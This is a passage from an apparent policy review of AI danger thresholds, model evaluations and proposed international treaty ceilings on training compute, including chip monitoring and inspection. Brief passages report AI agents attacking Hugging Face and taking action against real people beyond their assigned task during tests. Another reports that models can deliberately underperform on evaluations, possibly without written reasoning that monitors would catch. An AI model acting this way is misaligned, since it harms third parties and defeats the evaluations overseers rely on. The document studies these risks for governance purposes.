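Anterola and colleagues could not set a similar threshold for biology. Tests that cover only planning are too easy for current models, and trials that cover more of the process are not standardised and cannot be repeated by independent researchers. In Anthropic's trials, Opus 4 improved experts' protocol scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, just short of the 2-fold improvement that the company uses as a signal. Anthropic judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the differences may be noise, so a rule that depended on reaching exactly 2 would be unreliable.

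One proposed threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is that a model makes progress at least five times as fast as the existing trend for at least three months. This matches the developers' own wording fairly well, but it would come very late, because nobody could confirm it until AI had already made 15 months' worth of progress in three months.

The other tests can also come too late, but this is less of a problem because a developer can test unfinished versions during training. A test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

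Tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model and raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary set-up needed. AISI usually doesn't fine-tune the models it tests or give them as much computing time as they could use, and a determined attacker might do both.

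A model might also underperform on purpose. AISI has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, but it found no sign in more than 2,700 test transcripts of a model planning to do so unprompted. Its monitoring may have missed cases where the model didn't write down its reasoning.

A regulator that relies on tests also needs somewhere safe to run them. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people beyond their assigned task. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its work only around the start of October. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 during the pause, so more than one capable testing body can prevent a complete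 gap in testing.

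## Proposed treaty limits on training compute

California and the European Union use the number of operations used in training to decide which developers must report on and test their models. Some treaty proposals would use it to limit which models anyone may train. Such a limit would block useful models if set too low and could let a developer legally train a dangerous one if set too high.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A much more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers current AI development a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition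 to halt the development of AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The halt could last for decades.

### A ceiling at 10^24 operations

The draft sets four limits.

| What it limits | Limit | Rule above the limit | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without approval | 10^22 operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | It takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists won't cross it by accident |
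| Further training of existing models | 10^23 operations | Prohibited | Nobody can recall open-weight models, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
| New training | 10^24 operations | Prohibited | It is slightly below the compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 |
| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100 equivalents | Owners must move the chips to a declared site or have theirs monitored | Few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips, and 16 would take two years to reach 10^24 |

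The ceiling on new training is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Of the nine models in the earlier table of GPQA Diamond scores, only Llama 2 70B is clearly below the ceiling. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limit on further training could still allow a large improvement in a model's abilities. DeepSeek's main round of reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 16% to 78% and used between 6 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22 operations, according to the estimates given earlier. A similar run would be legal under the draft, and at the lower estimate it wouldn't need approval.

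The "Pause Button" proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mentions 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling on training compute and 10^20 operations a second as a possible limit for a cluster. Both figures come from other policy proposals, and the paper doesn't commit to either. An expert panel would revise the ceiling regularly, using broad capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the panel could lower the ceiling. This is a sensible way to update the ceiling, but it gives no basis for choosing the first one. The panel would also learn about a better training method only after someone had used it, so the ceiling would need a wide safety margin.

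### Where danger begins

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute would first produce a dangerously capable model. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose 10^24 because they don't expect models trained with that much compute using 2025 methods to be dangerous, and because it leaves some margin for methods to improve.

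The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and it evidently can't do that. The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations is therefore at least 500 times lower than the compute xAI would have needed to build superintelligence with its 2025 methods, though the exact margin is unknown.

The margin is much smaller for dangers short of superintelligence. Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 at its biology threshold as a precaution, and the five Chinese models that scored at least as high took only 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. A ceiling low enough to prevent superintelligence might therefore soon allow models that could help with biological weapons.

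The draft also depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. In August 2025, it said that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. It warns that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring. That warning matters more now that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra has broken into a well-defended simulated network without human help.

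### How often the ceiling would have to fall

The faster training methods improve, the faster a fixed ceiling would weaken. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but their institute, MIRI, has since published a much higher one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the most compute-efficient models, as Ho and colleagues did in their more direct check. The median yearly reduction is 16-fold, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the paper gives an overall estimate of about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

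A critic replying to the full post objected that the results for different capability levels varied too widely to trust, from about 1-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The author predicted that a year after its release, a developer could match it with 1.9 × 10^23, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Under either forecast, a developer in 2026 could match a model that the ceiling would have banned in 2025 while staying well below the ceiling.

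Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The table applies the earlier decay formula to a ceiling of 10^24.

| Yearly reduction in compute | To hold capability constant, the ceiling must halve every | Ceiling after one year | If the ceiling stays at 10^24, it allows a model like Grok 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.7 years |
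| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 5.0 × 10^22 | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |

At a rate of 10-fold a year, the coalition would have to halve the ceiling more than three times a year. The head of its technical body could make an urgent cut immediately, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto.

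The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. If it fell threefold a year, it would drop from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. If it fell 10-fold a year, that would take a little over one year. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This is also their main reason for restricting research. The draft would ban or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. A method unrelated to today's neural networks might need far less compute and make the ceiling irrelevant.

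A ceiling might itself slow some of this progress. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that help more at larger scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers limited to small runs would gain less from new ideas, and the ceiling could fall more slowly than the table suggests.

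The evidence for this is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a millionth of the proposed ceiling. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the recent progress came from better data, including text written by stronger models. The draft would allow those models to keep running, so developers could still train small models on their text.

Enforcing a research ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Their proposal also relies on whistleblowers. But they acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers.

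### What inspectors could see

Treaty inspectors could observe several physical quantities, but all of them describe the hardware.

| Observation | What it reveals | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most operations a site could perform in a given time | What the chips did |
| Size and networking of a cluster | Whether the chips could work together on one large training run | Whether they trained a model or ran a finished one |
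| Building power | Roughly how many chips were busy, if inspectors know the type | Whether the work was AI or other heavy computing |
| Heat seen from above | That a site uses a lot of power, even if its owner refuses entry | The same as for power, with less precision |

Measuring heat adds little to a good power reading, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. But satellites can detect heat without the owner's cooperation. They can also see the substations and transmission lines that large sites need.

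The next table combines the draft's timings, which assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, with the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Draft's deadline for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Day 10 |
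| 100 | 140 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues expect satellites and power records to work well for detecting the two largest cluster sizes. For smaller clusters, governments would depend more on sales records, compulsory registration and inspections. The clusters that are hardest to find also take the longest to reach the ceiling, which helps inspectors, but a lower ceiling would reduce this advantage. If it had to be lowered to 10^22, the 16 chips in the last row could reach it in a week.

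A large site is easy to find, but it could break the limit within a few hours, so occasional visits wouldn't be enough. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring, with measures such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeating some of the declared computations to check that the owner described them honestly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, rates physical inspection and rough power monitoring as ready to use. It found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work, such as climate simulation, as AI training. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated.

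The tools that a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters built into chips could count operations directly, and cryptographic records could show how a developer trained a model without revealing the model, but neither is ready. The review cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started when the review appeared in April 2026, the meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^24 operations in 2026 would take about 2 × 10^21 by late 2031, which is too little for the draft to require monitoring.

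### The case for a physical limit

A physical limit is attractive because rivals can check it without trusting each other. American and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to exchange their best models for testing, and each government could suspect the other of withholding its strongest model. Chips are easier to verify because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

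Arms control has relied on imperfect numbers before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, although a ship's weight doesn't determine how well it fights. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that such numbers prevent disputes over vaguer terms. But a warship of a given weight doesn't become ten times as powerful every year, so the naval limits could stay useful for longer than limits on training compute.

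The draft also gives up part of this advantage. A developer training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and hand over the finished model on request. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Rivals could keep their secrets only for models they had already trained and for very small new ones.

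### Objections to a ceiling

The approval rule would affect a lot of ordinary work. At the H100 speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, which many university groups could afford. Puri's finding that low limits disrupt legitimate computing applies more strongly here than to the American and European thresholds. Exemptions would help, but the coalition would have to judge many applications, and a slow decision could stop a small project.

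Concentration of power is a more serious objection. The draft's governing council would begin with only two members, and countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from those inside it. As a last resort, member countries could use cyberattacks or military force against a project they believed was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring, but argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligent system. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it, but if superintelligence is decades away, the treaty would create a powerful international authority long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

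A country could also leave the agreement and use the chips it already had. Under the draft's assumptions, a site with the computing capacity of Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations in about 11 days. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs of 2026 used that many. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on other countries to intervene in time.

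*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a pause on the production of new AI chips, which wouldn't require governments to agree on a limit for training operations. Rivals could verify the pause by monitoring chip factories. Its effectiveness would depend on how early it started, and the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 already need about 30 gigawatts to run.
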